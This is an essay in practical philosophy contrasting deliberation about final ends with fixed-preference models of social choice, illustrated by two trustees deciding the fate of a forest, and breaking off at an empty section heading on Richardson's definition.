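# Reasoning together about final ends, compared with aggregating fixed preferences

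## Final ends, preferences and the claim that we reason only about means

Practical reasoning is the thinking by which people settle what to do. Much of it concerns means, as when someone who wants to reach the coast by noon works out which train to take. Philosophers disagree about whether people can also reason about ends, the things for the sake of which they act. On one old and influential view, ends come from desire, upbringing or nature, and people can use reason only to find ways to attain them. Economists and decision theorists use a descendant of that view, the fixed-preference model, in which they take each person's ranking of outcomes as given and work out which choice would serve it best. The American philosopher Henry Richardson and several others hold instead that people can reason about what to seek for its own sake, and that by reasoning together they can make their ends more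 precise and sometimes change them.

Suppose two trustees, Ana and Ben, inherit a forest at the edge of a town and must decide together what to do with it. Ana's end is to keep the forest wild, and Ben's is to open it to the town. At first they see three options: close the forest to visitors, open it and build roads into it, or split it into a closed part and an open part. Ana ranks closing it first, splitting it second and building roads last. Ben ranks them in the opposite order.

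### Ends, means and rankings

An end is instrumental when a person seeks it only for what it leads to. Ben may want a council grant only because it would pay for a car park. A final end is something that a person seeks for its own sake, even if they also seek it for the sake of something else, so it need not be the last in a chain of ends. Aristotle's examples are honour, pleasure and virtue. In a passage quoted in Cammack's *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends* (2013), he says that people would want each of these even if nothing came of it, and that they also want them for the sake of happiness. The passage suggests a rough test. If Ana would still want a forest to be wild after learning that its wildness did nothing for the town's water or her own peace of mind, wildness is one of her final ends. Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, defines a narrower class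 of "ultimate ends", which people value solely for their own sake.

Means can be causal or constitutive. In *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, Wiggins (1980) contrasts causal means, such as a cloak against the cold or a drug that relieves pain, with things whose presence itself realises the end in whole or in part. These are usually called constitutive means, since they serve an end by being part of it or an instance of it. If Ana puts up a gate to keep cars out, the gate is a causal means to a wild forest. Letting dead trees lie where they fall is a constitutive means, because it is part of the forest's being wild rather than a cause of its becoming wild later.

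In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan objects that the term "constitutive means" makes two different kinds of thinking look alike. A person who respects a housemate's privacy knocks and waits for an answer. Knocking is what respecting privacy amounts to in that situation, not a tool for bringing about a state of affairs in which privacy is respected. Sylvan takes another case from Richardson. A diner who wants something light and vegetarian finds that the only such dish on the menu is a salad, and thinks it would be very nice. The diner now wants the salad for its own sake. Sylvan allows that if the salad had merely seemed tolerable to someone who needed a vegetarian meal, ordering it might have been a means after all. The objection is fair, but the term is convenient and can be kept as long as readers remember that a constitutive means need not be a tool.

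A preference is a comparison, as when Ana prefers closing the forest to splitting it. When a person's comparisons are complete and consistent enough, a theorist can represent them by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. Ana's might assign 3 to closing, 2 to splitting and 1 to roads, which records her ranking but doesn't explain it.

An end differs from the option at the top of such a ranking, since people with different ends can rank the options the same way. A neighbour who cares only about quiet may rank the three options as Ana does, yet would not mind if the trees died, as long as the forest stayed quiet. Ana could also change her ranking without changing her end. If she came to believe that a closed forest would fill with dry brush and burn, she might move the split to the top of her list while still wanting wildness as much as before.

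Ana's end can also help her judge a new option that nobody had thought of, whereas a ranking of three options has no place for a fourth. A decision theorist can rightly answer that a full ranking would cover every possible state of the forest, but people seldom have one. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, report a point that many philosophers have made, that our basic aims are often inchoate. Someone may want to succeed in a career and be loyal to friends, with no clear idea of what either requires. Such a person must make the aims more specific (philosophers call this specification) before drawing a rank-ordering of outcomes from them. If that is right, the ranking is a product of thinking about the end, and cannot be the same thing as the end.

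### Aristotle on what we deliberate about

The claim that we reason only about means has two main historical sources. The older is Aristotle's remark in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that "we deliberate not about ends but about means." A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade. Each assumes the end and works backwards, asking what would produce it, then what would produce that, until he reaches something he can do himself. Aristotle compares this to the analysis of a geometrical construction, in which the last step found is the first carried out. Ana, for example, wants to keep cars out of the forest. For that she needs a gate, and for the gate she needs a carpenter, so she picks up the telephone. If she finds that a step is impossible, for example because she cannot get the money, she gives up the search.

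The remark is part of Aristotle's longer argument about what people can deliberate about. He says that no sensible person deliberates about the solstices or about finding treasure, and no Spartan deliberates about the best constitution for the Scythians, because none of these things is in the deliberator's power. He adds that deliberation has to stop somewhere, or it would go on forever.

How much the remark rules out depends on how "means" is read. The Greek phrase is closer to "things toward the end". On a narrow reading, it covers only causal means, and deliberation has no part in fixing ends. On a wider reading, which Wiggins defends and Cammack describes as the received view of the last couple of generations, it also covers the constituents of an end. In a passage Cammack quotes, Wiggins gives the example of someone who wants an interesting holiday or an amusing evening but has only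 a very vague description of it. The person has to work out what would really qualify as an amusing evening, and until that is clear there is nothing for a means to be a means to. Russell (2014), in *Phronesis and the Virtues*, finds three parts in Aristotelian decision-making: an indeterminate end, the work of making it determinate in the case at hand, and the search for effective means.

Much of the case for the wider reading rests on Aristotle's account of happiness. He describes happiness as consisting of several goods, including health, friendship, honour and virtue. People want these goods for the sake of happiness, so they seem to be means, and therefore things we can deliberate about. But they are also parts of happiness, so deliberating about them is deliberating about the ultimate end. Defenders add that a doctor who does not now ask whether to heal must once have asked whether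 to become a doctor. The philosophical worry behind the wider reading is that, as the scholar Terence Irwin argued, reason has no influence on our ultimate ends if it only finds means to ends set by desire.

Cammack rejects the wider reading. She argues that if "things toward the end" already includes the question of what the end is, "deliberating about the end" has nothing left to refer to, and a distinction Aristotle draws several times is empty. She also notes that when he inquires into happiness he writes of considering, examining, searching and defining, but never of deliberating. On her account, Aristotle takes deliberation to be only the part of reasoning that deals with what the deliberator can change, and nobody can change what human flourishing consists in, because nature fixes it. A different part of the intellect grasps ends, so they lie outside deliberation but still within reason.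 Even her strict reading therefore does not support the view that ends are mere desires.

She also argues that a trip to the pub and a game of pool are possible means to an amusing evening, not definitions of one, since the meanings of words belong to a whole linguistic community and no individual can decide them. She seems right that someone who settles on the pub has not redefined anything. But the hours at the pub are not a means to the amusing evening in the way that the taxi there is; if things go well, they are the evening. Wiggins needs to show only that it takes thought to see what would realise an end, and that this thought is not about causes. An argument about how Aristotle used the verb "deliberate" does not affect either point.

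She criticizes the idea of deliberating about ends, but she also concludes in her article that a community can alter what doctoring is for, even though no individual can. In her view, whether treating patients well includes prolonging life at any cost, or assisting a suicide, is a practical question that a whole community deliberates about and answers through its laws and conventions. However, even a community cannot decide by vote that friendship is no longer part of the good life.

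Scholars still disagree about how a person comes to see which ends are good. In *Aristotle on the Cognition of Value*, Hämäläinen defends the traditional view that this requires the rational part of the soul, against Jessica Moss's argument that good habits may be enough. On Agnes Callard's reading, Aristotle and Hume both thought that an end must stay fixed while someone deliberates about how to reach it. But she also holds that Aristotle's deliberator must reach health or wealth in a way that keeps it good for the person who gains it, just as a geometer must construct a square by the rules and not just draw something that looks like one.

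### Hume on reason and the passions

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, placed no such ethical condition on deliberation. He wrote in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions." By passions he meant desires and aversions as well as emotions such as anger and fear.

He gives two arguments for this, the first of which concerns motivation. He holds that reason has two functions, tracing abstract relations among ideas, as in mathematics, and discovering causes and effects. Arithmetic alone does not move anyone to act; a merchant adds up an account because he wants to know what sum will pay the debt. Knowledge of causes also does not move anyone who is indifferent to both the cause and the effect. Reason can therefore direct an impulse but not create one. Only a contrary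 impulse could hold a passion back, so reason cannot oppose a passion either.

Hume's other argument is that passions, unlike beliefs, represent nothing, and so cannot be false or contrary to reason. An angry man, he thinks, is no more making a claim about some other object than a man who is thirsty or more than five feet tall. People call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when it leads them to choose means that will not work, but even then the fault lies in the judgment. For example, someone who longs for a fruit stops longing for it on learning that it does not taste as expected. Without a mistake of this kind, a passion is not open to rational criticism. Hume accepts that, on this view, it is not contrary to reason for a man to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger.

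Hume returned to the subject in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his later *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. If a man is asked why he exercises, Hume says, he will answer that he wants to keep his health. If asked why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he can give no reason. He might have answered instead that he needs health for his work, work for money, and money for pleasure, but he can give no reason for wanting pleasure either. Hume concludes that "something must be desirable on its own account", because the series of reasons cannot go on for ever.

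Aristotle also feared this regress. The argument is sound, but it establishes only that the question "what do you want that for?" has a last answer. We can also ask the man who exercises what he counts as health. He may want to be able to run ten miles, or only to climb the stairs without pain, and neither answer gives a further purpose for health. Hume's chain of questions does not settle whether some of these answers are better than others or whether each merely reports another passion, and much of the modern dispute is about this.

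Hume's own view probably differed from the one now called Humean. Peter Millican, in *Hume's Ethics* (2023), denies that Hume was a moral sceptic or an irrationalist and holds that he gave reason a major role in determining moral principles. Wallace and Kiesewetter, by contrast, point out that the principle that one must take the necessary means to one's ends is itself a norm, so a thoroughgoing sceptic about norms ought to reject it too, which may be closer to what Hume intended. The position that matters today accepts reasoning about means but denies that there is any reasoning about final ends. Wallace and Kiesewetter find this view especially widespread in the social sciences.

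A modern Humean can consider a person's ends together. Someone's desire for leisure may have to give way if it frustrates their professional success and they care more about success. Reasoning then involves finding the action that best advances all of the person's ends, an idea that leads easily to utility functions. This allows a kind of criticism of ends, but only by appeal to other ends the person already has.

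### What the trustees can reason about

A Humean adviser could help Ana and Ben a good deal by checking their factual beliefs. Ben may believe that the townspeople will not come unless they can drive in, and Ana that a single walker will frighten off the owls. Either may be wrong, and evidence could change how they rank the options. But suppose they know all the relevant facts, and Ana still wants the forest wild and Ben still wants it open. Then they can only trade, by dividing the land or by one paying the other to give way, and each judges the result by the same end as before.

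Someone who thinks we can also reason about ends would have Ana and Ben first ask what they mean by "wild" and "open". A wild forest could be one that nobody enters, one without engines, or one in which nobody plants or fells trees. An open forest could be one where people can drive to the middle, or one that any child in the town can walk to after school. Some of these meanings conflict, since a forest that nobody enters is not open to anybody. But a forest with footpaths and no roads, which was not among the three options, might be both wild and open in senses that Ana and Ben would accept on reflection.

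The footpath option is little evidence by itself that anyone reasoned about ends. A surveyor with no interest in anybody's ends could have suggested it, and the trustees could have accepted it as a better compromise than the split. It would be stronger evidence if Ana came to think that a forest without engines is the wildness worth seeking, rather than a lesser version of what she wanted before. The question is whether she and Ben must trade their ends off against each other or can reason about what "wild" and "open" should mean.

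## How choice works when preferences are taken as fixed

Economists and decision theorists have worked out in detail how people like Ana and Ben could reach a decision without changing what they want. A fixed-preference model takes the trustees' rankings as given. A theorist may then put them to a vote, add them up or use them to work out a bargain.

### From rankings to numbers

The numbers 3, 2 and 1 used earlier for Ana's ranking showed only the order of her options, so 300, 2 and 1 would have worked equally well. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get more informative numbers from a person's choices among gambles. Suppose Ana can choose between a guaranteed split and a lottery that results in either closing the forest, which she likes best, or opening it with roads, which she likes least.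 She takes the lottery if closing is almost certain and the split if closing is very unlikely. At some probability in between, she is indifferent. If that probability is 40 per cent, and a theorist sets the value of closing at 10 and opening at 0, then splitting is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4.

This works for anyone whose preferences meet four conditions. The person can compare any two lotteries. The comparisons are transitive, so that someone who prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*. They are continuous, which means that some lottery between *x* and *z* is exactly as good as *y*. Finally, if the person prefers *x* to *y*, then replacing *y* with *x* as a prize in a larger lottery makes that lottery better. Given these conditions, there is a utility function *u* such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

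p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₖu(xₖ)

where each p is the probability of the outcome beside it. Many people break the last condition in experiments, so defenders usually present the four as standards of consistent choice and not as a description of how people behave.

A theorist can multiply all of Ana's numbers by a positive constant, or add the same amount to each, without changing what they represent, just as one can switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Each number shows only where an option falls between that person's own best and worst, so if Ana has a 10 for closing and Ben has a 10 for opening, it does not follow that closing matters as much to her as opening does to him.

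### Arrow's theorem

Social choice theory is the study of aggregation, which means combining several people's preferences into a choice or ranking for the group. In his 1950 article *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Kenneth Arrow asked whether any procedure could turn several people's rankings into a group ranking as consistent as a rational individual's. He expanded the article into a book, *Social Choice and Individual Values*, which contains the classic statement of the assumption that preferences are fixed. In a passage quoted in Cohen's *Social Choice*, Arrow says he treats what people value as "data", which the process of deciding cannot change.

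He used "values" to mean more than a taste for one's own comfort. In the article he lets people rank whole states of society by any standard they think relevant. A believer in equality might rank them by how equal incomes are, and someone who cares about status might rank them by his own position relative to everyone else. Ana's wish for a wild forest therefore counts in full, even if she never visits it.

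Arrow began from a puzzle that the Marquis de Condorcet had discovered in the eighteenth century. Suppose three townspeople vote on the forest:

| Voter | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | Closing | Splitting | Opening |
| Dov | Splitting | Opening | Closing |
| Ema | Opening | Closing | Splitting |

Carla and Ema prefer closing to splitting, and Carla and Dov prefer splitting to opening. A consistent group would then prefer closing to opening, but Dov and Ema prefer opening to closing. The majority's preferences run in a circle, so whichever option the three adopt, two of them prefer the same alternative. The result also depends on the order of voting. If they vote first between closing and splitting and then put the winner against opening, opening wins, but if they start with splitting against opening, closing wins.

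Not every group has this problem. Ana and Ben's rankings are exact opposites, so on a committee of three they would cancel each other out and the third member would decide every vote. Discussion before a vote may also help groups to avoid some of these difficulties, as List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, points out. Arrow wanted to know whether a better rule than majority voting could avoid them altogether. In the form now standard, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out, he required five things of a rule:

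- It must give a result for every combination of rankings that the members might have (unrestricted domain).
- The result must be a consistent ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle (social ordering).
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking must agree (weak Pareto).
- There must be no member whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others want (non-dictatorship).
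- The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how the members rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

Arrow's theorem is that, when there are more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions.

Applied to the trustees, Arrow's proof for two people starts by supposing that some rule meets the conditions, and that Ana gets her way when she prefers closing to splitting and Ben prefers the reverse. Suppose Ana ranks closing first, splitting second and opening last, while Ben ranks splitting first, opening second and closing last. The group must rank closing above splitting, because Ana gets her way on that pair, and splitting above opening, because both trustees do. To be consistent, it must also rank closing above opening. Only Ana prefers closing to opening, so by independence she gets her way on that pair too whenever Ben opposes her. Arrow repeats the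 step until she gets her way on every pair, which makes her a dictator.

The same argument applies to Ben, so the rule must declare a tie whenever the two disagree about a pair. This rule also fails if Ana keeps the same ranking and Ben ranks opening first, closing second and splitting last. Both prefer closing to splitting, so the group must too. They disagree about closing and opening, and about splitting and opening, so both of those pairs must tie. But if closing and splitting each tie with opening, they should tie with each other, which contradicts the group's preference for closing over splitting. With the rankings Ana and Ben actually have, a tie on every pair is consistent, though useless. The contradiction arises because the rule must also handle other rankings they might have had.

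The political scientist William Riker concluded that democracy, understood as government by the will of the people, is an incoherent idea. List reports that fewer theorists now accept this and that many have looked for one of Arrow's conditions to relax. The usual candidate is independence. Arrow defended it with an example from club elections, in which three members rank four candidates and award 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. Two members rank them *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*, and the other ranks them *z*, *w*, *x*, *y*. Candidate *x* wins with 10 points to 8 for *z*. If *y* drops out and the members score the remaining three, *x* and *z* tie, which looks arbitrary because nobody has changed their mind about either. But *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) questions independence, while accepting Arrow's other conditions as minimal requirements for a rational, benevolent and impartial planner.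 It discusses an argument in which Pearce considers a choice between two options for five kindergarten children and concludes that the planner needs to know more than which option each child prefers.

A planner might want to know how strong people's preferences are. Arrow left this out because he thought it made no sense to compare one person's utility with another's.

### Adding utilities and bargaining over them

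The economist John Harsanyi used numbers where Arrow had used rankings. In a theorem of 1955 he assumed that each member's preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that the group's preferences do too, and that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

W(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x)

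Here uᵢ(x) is the utility of option *x* to member *i*, and aᵢ is the weight on that member's utility. The theorem is surprising because none of the assumptions involves addition. However, it does not determine the weights, so somebody has to choose them by judging how Ana's gains compare with Ben's, a kind of comparison Arrow rejected. Harsanyi thought people could make this comparison by imagining that they had an equal chance of being each member of the group, with that member's tastes.

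Suppose Ben's utilities mirror Ana's, so that he values closing at 0, splitting at 4 and opening at 10. If the trustees cannot agree, a court will sell the forest, which is worth 0 to both. With equal weights the figures are:

| Option | Ana | Ben | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Splitting | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Opening | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Coin toss between closing and opening | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |

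Going by the sum, closing and opening tie at 10 and splitting comes last, so the trustees should give everything to one person, either one, and nothing to the other. The economist Peter Diamond objected to this feature of Harsanyi's theory in 1967. A coin toss also scores 10, so on Harsanyi's account it is no better than handing the forest to Ana, although many people would think the toss fairer.

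John Nash treated the problem as one of bargaining. In his model each party has a fallback, the utility it will get if the talks fail. Writing the fallbacks as d with a subscript for each trustee, the solution is the agreement that maximises

(u_Ana(x) − d_Ana) × (u_Ben(x) − d_Ben)

among those that leave neither party worse off than its fallback. According to Tu and Goel (2026), in *Anchored Sequential Deliberation*, theorists favour this formula because it is the only one with four properties. The result does not depend on the units or zero points of the utilities. No other agreement would be better for one party without being worse for the other. Parties in identical positions get identical treatment. And if some of the agreements that the parties would not have chosen become unavailable, the result stays the same. (This last property is also known as independence of irrelevant alternatives,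 but it differs from Arrow's condition.)

With only the three original options, splitting wins with a product of 16. But Nash allowed the parties to agree on lotteries. If a lottery gives closing a probability of *p* and opening the rest, the product is 10p × 10(1 − p), which is greatest when *p* is one half. A coin toss therefore beats the split with a product of 25, and both trustees prefer it, since each expects 5 from the toss and only 4 from the split. This follows from what Ana's 4 means, even if tossing a coin for a forest seems absurd. Her 4 means that she would take any lottery that gave closing more than a 40 per cent chance over the split, so if she would refuse the toss, 4 was the wrong number.

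The two formulas depend on different facts. If a theorist doubles all of Ana's numbers and leaves the weights alone, closing has the highest sum, at 20, while Nash's solution does not change. If instead the court would keep the forest half closed, so that failed talks would be worth 4 to Ana and still 0 to Ben, the sums stay the same but Nash's solution becomes a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of closing. Ana gains 7 − 4 = 3 over her fallback and Ben gains 3 over his, for a product of 9. Ana gets more because she has less to lose if the talks fail, even though the case for wildness is no better.

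The trustees can do all of these calculations without asking what Ana means by "wild". If a surveyor suggests footpaths without roads, each trustee has to give that option a number too. If both gave it 7, it would win by either formula, with a sum of 14 and a product of 49. But Ana might give it 3 if by "wild" she means that nobody enters the forest, and 7 if she means that there are no engines in it. She has to decide which she means before anyone can apply the formulas.

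### Reasons for holding preferences fixed

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), Latin for "there is no arguing about tastes", the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker gave a methodological reason for taking preferences as fixed. They proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar from one person to another. They argued that an economist who can appeal to a change of taste can explain any behaviour after the event but predict none of it. Under their proposal, the economist must instead look for a change in prices, incomes or skills.

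Their best-known example is someone who listens to more and more music. On their account people do not want recordings and concert tickets as such. They combine them with time and skill to produce something they do want, which Stigler and Becker call music appreciation. Listening builds skill, and with more skill each further hour yields more appreciation. Appreciation becomes cheaper, in effect, and so the person "buys" more of it, with the same tastes as before. In the same way, if Ben spends a year walking in the forest and stops asking for roads, an economist could say that he always wanted to enjoy the forest and has become better at enjoying it on foot. (Other theorists would say that he has found out what his utility function was all along.)

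Assuming stable tastes is a good rule for research, since "his tastes changed" is often an excuse for not looking further. But the stable tastes in these explanations are for very abstract things, and an economist who can always suppose that some hidden skill has grown can explain any behaviour as easily as one who supposes that tastes have changed. Stigler and Becker can answer that skills depend on things one can measure, such as hours of practice, so in the case of music their explanation can be tested. This still does not show that Ben's ends stayed the same, because the method assumes that they did.

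Many defenders of fixed-preference models use a utility function only to represent choices, and make no claim about psychology. Ana's 4 summarises how she would choose among lotteries, whatever thoughts led her there, and List notes that the study of aggregation does not assume that people are selfish. A defender can therefore accept everything Wiggins says about working out what would make an evening amusing, and add that people do this thinking before the model applies. In what List calls the mixed model, people deliberate and then vote, and the voting rule works on whatever preferences they have by then. Cohen draws a related distinction between taking preferences as given and demanding that a rule give a rational result whatever the preferences are. Social choice theorists do the first, in that they do not model how a decision process shapes preferences, but they could reject the second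 and restrict the inputs to reasonable rankings. These replies are a good defence against the charge that the models get human beings wrong, but a theory that only represents Ana's choices cannot help her decide what to want.

One moral defence of taking preferences as fixed is that it respects people as they are. Arrow required that the group be able to reach any outcome its members unanimously want, so that no preference is taboo, and he called the underlying idea citizens' sovereignty. He contrasted it with the view that there is a social good independent of anyone's desires, which philosophers might discover. He observed that people had used this view to justify rule by religious and secular elites, though he added that it does not necessarily lead there. Anyone who offers to improve Ana's ends should have to explain what entitles them to do so. But Arrow also saw that respecting people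 does not settle which of their preferences should count. A man may be as upset that there are heathens in Central Africa as he is that factory smoke ruins his grounds. The two dislikes are formally alike, and Arrow accepted that counting one and ignoring the other is a value judgement.

Taking preferences as fixed can also protect people against manipulation. If a mediator talks Ana into wanting roads, the mediator can then report that the outcome suits her perfectly. Observers who judge decisions only by the preferences people have afterwards will always approve of successful manipulation. Ana's ranking from before the meeting is a better benchmark because the mediator could not have influenced it. Manipulation is a real worry in politics. Elster (1986) contrasts aggregating given preferences with transforming them through rational discussion, and remarks that the economist Joseph Schumpeter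 blurred this line by insisting that politicians shape and manipulate what voters want. But people's earlier preferences may also be the result of manipulation. If a road-builder's advertisements made Ben want roads last year, a mediator who holds his preferences fixed this year preserves the effect of the advertisements. Taking preferences as fixed also doesn't stop people from lying about them. If the trustees simply added up the utilities they reported, Ana could win by writing 20 where she should have written 10.

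### Deliberation in which nobody changes their mind

Recent formal work has added discussion to the fixed-preference model. *Deliberation via Matching* (Munagala, Ye and Zhang, 2026) represents voters and options as points in a space, where voters prefer options closer to them. A planner sees only the voters' rankings and has to pick an option whose total distance from the voters is small. The paper measures a rule by its distortion, the worst possible ratio of the selected option's total distance to the best option's.

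Suppose closing and opening are two units apart and a hundred townspeople vote. Fifty are about one unit from each option but slightly closer to closing, and the other fifty are exactly at opening. The vote is tied. If the tie-break picks closing, the townspeople's total distance from the outcome is about 50 × 1 + 50 × 2 = 150, compared with about 50 for opening. When a planner has only the rankings, no rule that works without chance can guarantee a better ratio than this three to one.

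Munagala and colleagues analyse a protocol in which the planner pairs voters who disagree about two options and lets each pair talk. The pair then supports the option with the smaller combined distance. Here each pair has a lukewarm supporter of closing and a keen supporter of opening. Their combined distance is 1 + 2 = 3 from closing and 1 + 0 = 1 from opening, so all fifty pairs support opening. The planner counts the pairs' choices along with the original votes, and opening wins. With two options, this protocol provably lowers the worst-case ratio from 3 to 2. With more options, rules that use only head-to-head contests cannot guarantee a ratio below about 3.11 without deliberation. With deliberation, one such rule guarantees 3, which equals the best possible guarantee for rules that use neither chance nor deliberation.

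The model assumes that deliberation leaves individual preferences unchanged. In a large electorate only a small sample need take part, so the population's preferences would stay the same even if the participants changed their minds. The conversations reveal how much each side cares, which real conversations can do and rankings alone cannot. But this is also close to Harsanyi's sum on a small scale, since the pair adds up distances that the model assumes are comparable. In this model, a supporter of opening can show her partner that she cares a great deal, but she cannot show him why.

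Tu and Goel's model comes closer to the experience of drafting a document together. Their example is a research lab whose professor writes the first draft of a lab rule, after which randomly chosen pairs of students revise it. Each student has an ideal version, represented as a point on a line from 0 to 1. Before a pair bargains, both shift their stated positions towards the current draft, since large changes take effort and can cause friction. They then reach the Nash solution, with the current draft as their fallback. If *U* and *V* are the two ideals, O_old is the current draft and λ measures the pull of that draft, the new draft is

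O_new = (1 − λ) × median(U, V, O_old) + λ × O_old

A group could draft rules for the forest this way, with 0 for closed and 1 for fully open. If the draft stands at 0.5, the ideals are 0.7 and 0.9, and λ is one half, the median of the three numbers is 0.7 and the new draft is 0.6. If the ideals are instead 0.2 and 0.9, they lie on opposite sides of the draft, so the median is 0.5 and the draft doesn't change.

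Tu and Goel find that with a stronger pull, the starting point affects the drafts for longer, but the drafts eventually cluster more tightly. In the long run, the expected distance between the draft and people's ideals never rises as the pull grows. When ideals are spread evenly along the line, the average distortion is about 1.14 with no pull and approaches the perfect value of 1 as the pull becomes very strong. In the worst case, it is about 1.21 however strong the pull is. Only the stances people express change. A student who makes a concession on Monday still has the same ideal on Tuesday, and Tu and Goel measure the quality of the draft against those original ideals.

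Munagala and colleagues, and Tu and Goel, model ways in which a group's decision can improve after a discussion while every member's ends stay the same. This weakens one argument for reasoning about ends, which infers from the better decision that the members have improved their ends.

### Justified and arbitrary changes of preference

People sometimes change their rankings. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, a paper on how AI systems and institutions could serve what people value, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed-preference theorists struggle to distinguish progress from arbitrary change because a ranking cannot include reasons. A ranking can record that someone puts honesty above convenience, but not that she does so because honesty makes trust possible. Their example of such progress is the shift from accepting slavery to rejecting it, which in a model of this kind looks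 like any other change in what people happen to prefer.

Suppose that, in the forest example, Ana raises her utility for footpaths from 3 to 7. She may have realised while talking to Ben that she loves wild places because they have no machines. Or the meeting may have gone on until midnight and worn her down. The recorded change is the same in either case.

Economists and philosophers have tried to repair the models. Some leave out choices that people make under conditions such as addiction, some "launder" preferences by correcting for ignorance and bias, and others add preferences about which preferences to have. Edelman and colleagues regard these as real advances but argue, rightly it seems, that each depends on a judgement from outside the model, such as what counts as full information. The slavery case also shows the limits of such corrections. Better information would have removed many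 of the false beliefs that slaveholders used to defend themselves, but a slaveholder who knew all the facts and still did not care would have preferences that, on Hume's view, were not contrary to reason.

A defender's best reply starts from the point that recording Ana's utilities at two times does not commit a theorist to rating all changes as equally good. The theorist can also restrict which changes to attribute to deliberation, as Ertemel (2026) does in *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation*. Ertemel considers a person who ranks options in two fixed ways, by their consequences now and by their consequences later, and who is then prompted to think more about the later ones. The facts and the options stay the same. If the person now reverses a choice between two options, the new choice must be the better one in the long term. For example, a household that ranks charity above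 a newer car in the long term might give up the car to donate more after such a prompt, but the prompt could not cause a switch from charity to the car. Ertemel also proves that if the emphasis on later consequences keeps growing, the person never returns to an abandoned option. Ertemel derives these testable limits on preference change without asking why the person made either choice.

The defender can add that anyone who calls a change justified, whether a critic or a supporter of the models, needs a standard for doing so. Edelman and colleagues suggest that a new value may improve on an old one by correcting an error or omission in it, but somebody still has to decide what counts as an error. On this view, such contested judgements should be kept separate from the mathematics so that everyone can see them.

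This reply answers the charge that fixed-preference theorists must treat all changes alike. Edelman and colleagues partly accept it, since they allow that a theorist could encode reasons in a very large description of the options and that a few economists do model deliberate changes of preference. But Ertemel's result also shows what such restrictions leave out. If Ben is prompted to think about the long term, the result fixes the direction in which his choices may move, but it does not determine whether he ought to give the long term more weight. By the same logic, a prompt to think about next summer would allow the opposite moves. Nor do the numbers show whether Ana was right to go from 3 to 7. To judge that, someone would have to compare what she used to mean by a wild forest with what she means now, and ask whether the second is a better understanding of the first or a different thing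 that she has come to want instead.

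## What it is to specify an end

Whether Ana now understands wildness better or wants something else depends on how her new end relates to her old one. Richardson calls the relation "specification" when the new end is a more definite version of the old one. The philosophers Aurel Kolnai and David Wiggins had already argued that treating deciding as a search for means to a fixed end leaves out the hardest part.

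### Ends too vague to act on

Kolnai reversed Aristotle's remark in the title of his paper *Deliberation is of Ends* (1962). If an end is truly settled, asking which means will achieve it is asking what causes what. Once Ana has decided to keep cars out, an engineer who has never cared about forests can tell her which gate will work. On this view, reasoning about means is theoretical reasoning, which leads to beliefs about how things are, and the properly practical question is what to seek. Sylvan counts Kolnai and Bernard Williams among those who think that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends.

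The argument proves less than the title suggests. A follower of Hume could agree with Kolnai about means and conclude that there is no specifically practical reasoning, only reasoning about facts, which people then use to act on their desires. Kolnai also had a simpler complaint, which is harder to dismiss. Metapsychology's *Varieties of Practical Reasoning*, a review of an anthology, lists Kolnai and Wiggins among several philosophers who object that the standard form of practical reasoning treats the end as something that cannot be modified or abandoned. People who look for means often discover the drawbacks of pursuing an end and then reconsider it. If the only gate that works would also shut out the children who walk to school through the forest, Ana also has to think about whether to keep or change the end the gate was meant to serve.

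Wiggins is concerned with ends that are too vague, like the amusing evening in his example. He reads Aristotle as treating specifying an end as partly an intellectual problem, which belongs to practical wisdom and which people can get wrong. He thinks this explains why Aristotle says that choices reveal character better than actions do. A self-indulgent man's choices show that he has misconceived the end. Hume could not say this, since he held that passions cannot be mistaken.

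Another example is Aramis, an automated transport system discussed in Millgram's *Specificationism* (2008). French government bodies and their main contractor, Matra Transport, spent about half a billion francs on it during the 1970s and 1980s. A passenger would sit down, enter a destination and ride there with no changes or stops. A commuter who hears this description may well want someone to build the system, but Millgram asks, "build what?" The description does not settle how many people share a car, how many stations there are, or how a car gets past another that is stopping, so nobody could ask a supplier to bid on a part. Different answers give different machines, and engineers cannot look for means until somebody has chosen among them.

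The thin goal of Aramis does not by itself explain why the project failed. Research and development ran from 1969 to 1987, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Journey More Important than its Destination*, so the designers had years to make the goal more specific. The library summary of sociologist Bruno Latour's book on the project, *Aramis, or, The love of technology* (1996), attributes the failure to electronic couplings that proved too complex and expensive, and to a loss of political will. Fabric of Paris' *Transport that never was* (2020) holds that pursuing a purpose for which nobody had designed it compromised the project. Millgram's point still holds if these explanations are right, because engineers had to decide what Aramis was before anyone could find its couplings too expensive.

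But Aramis was a means to something else. When its designers had to choose between a small car and a large one, they could ask which would serve commuters better. Ana has no such further purpose, since she wants the forest to be wild for its own sake. If she can reason her way to a more definite end, she must do it without treating wildness as a means.

### Richardson's definition

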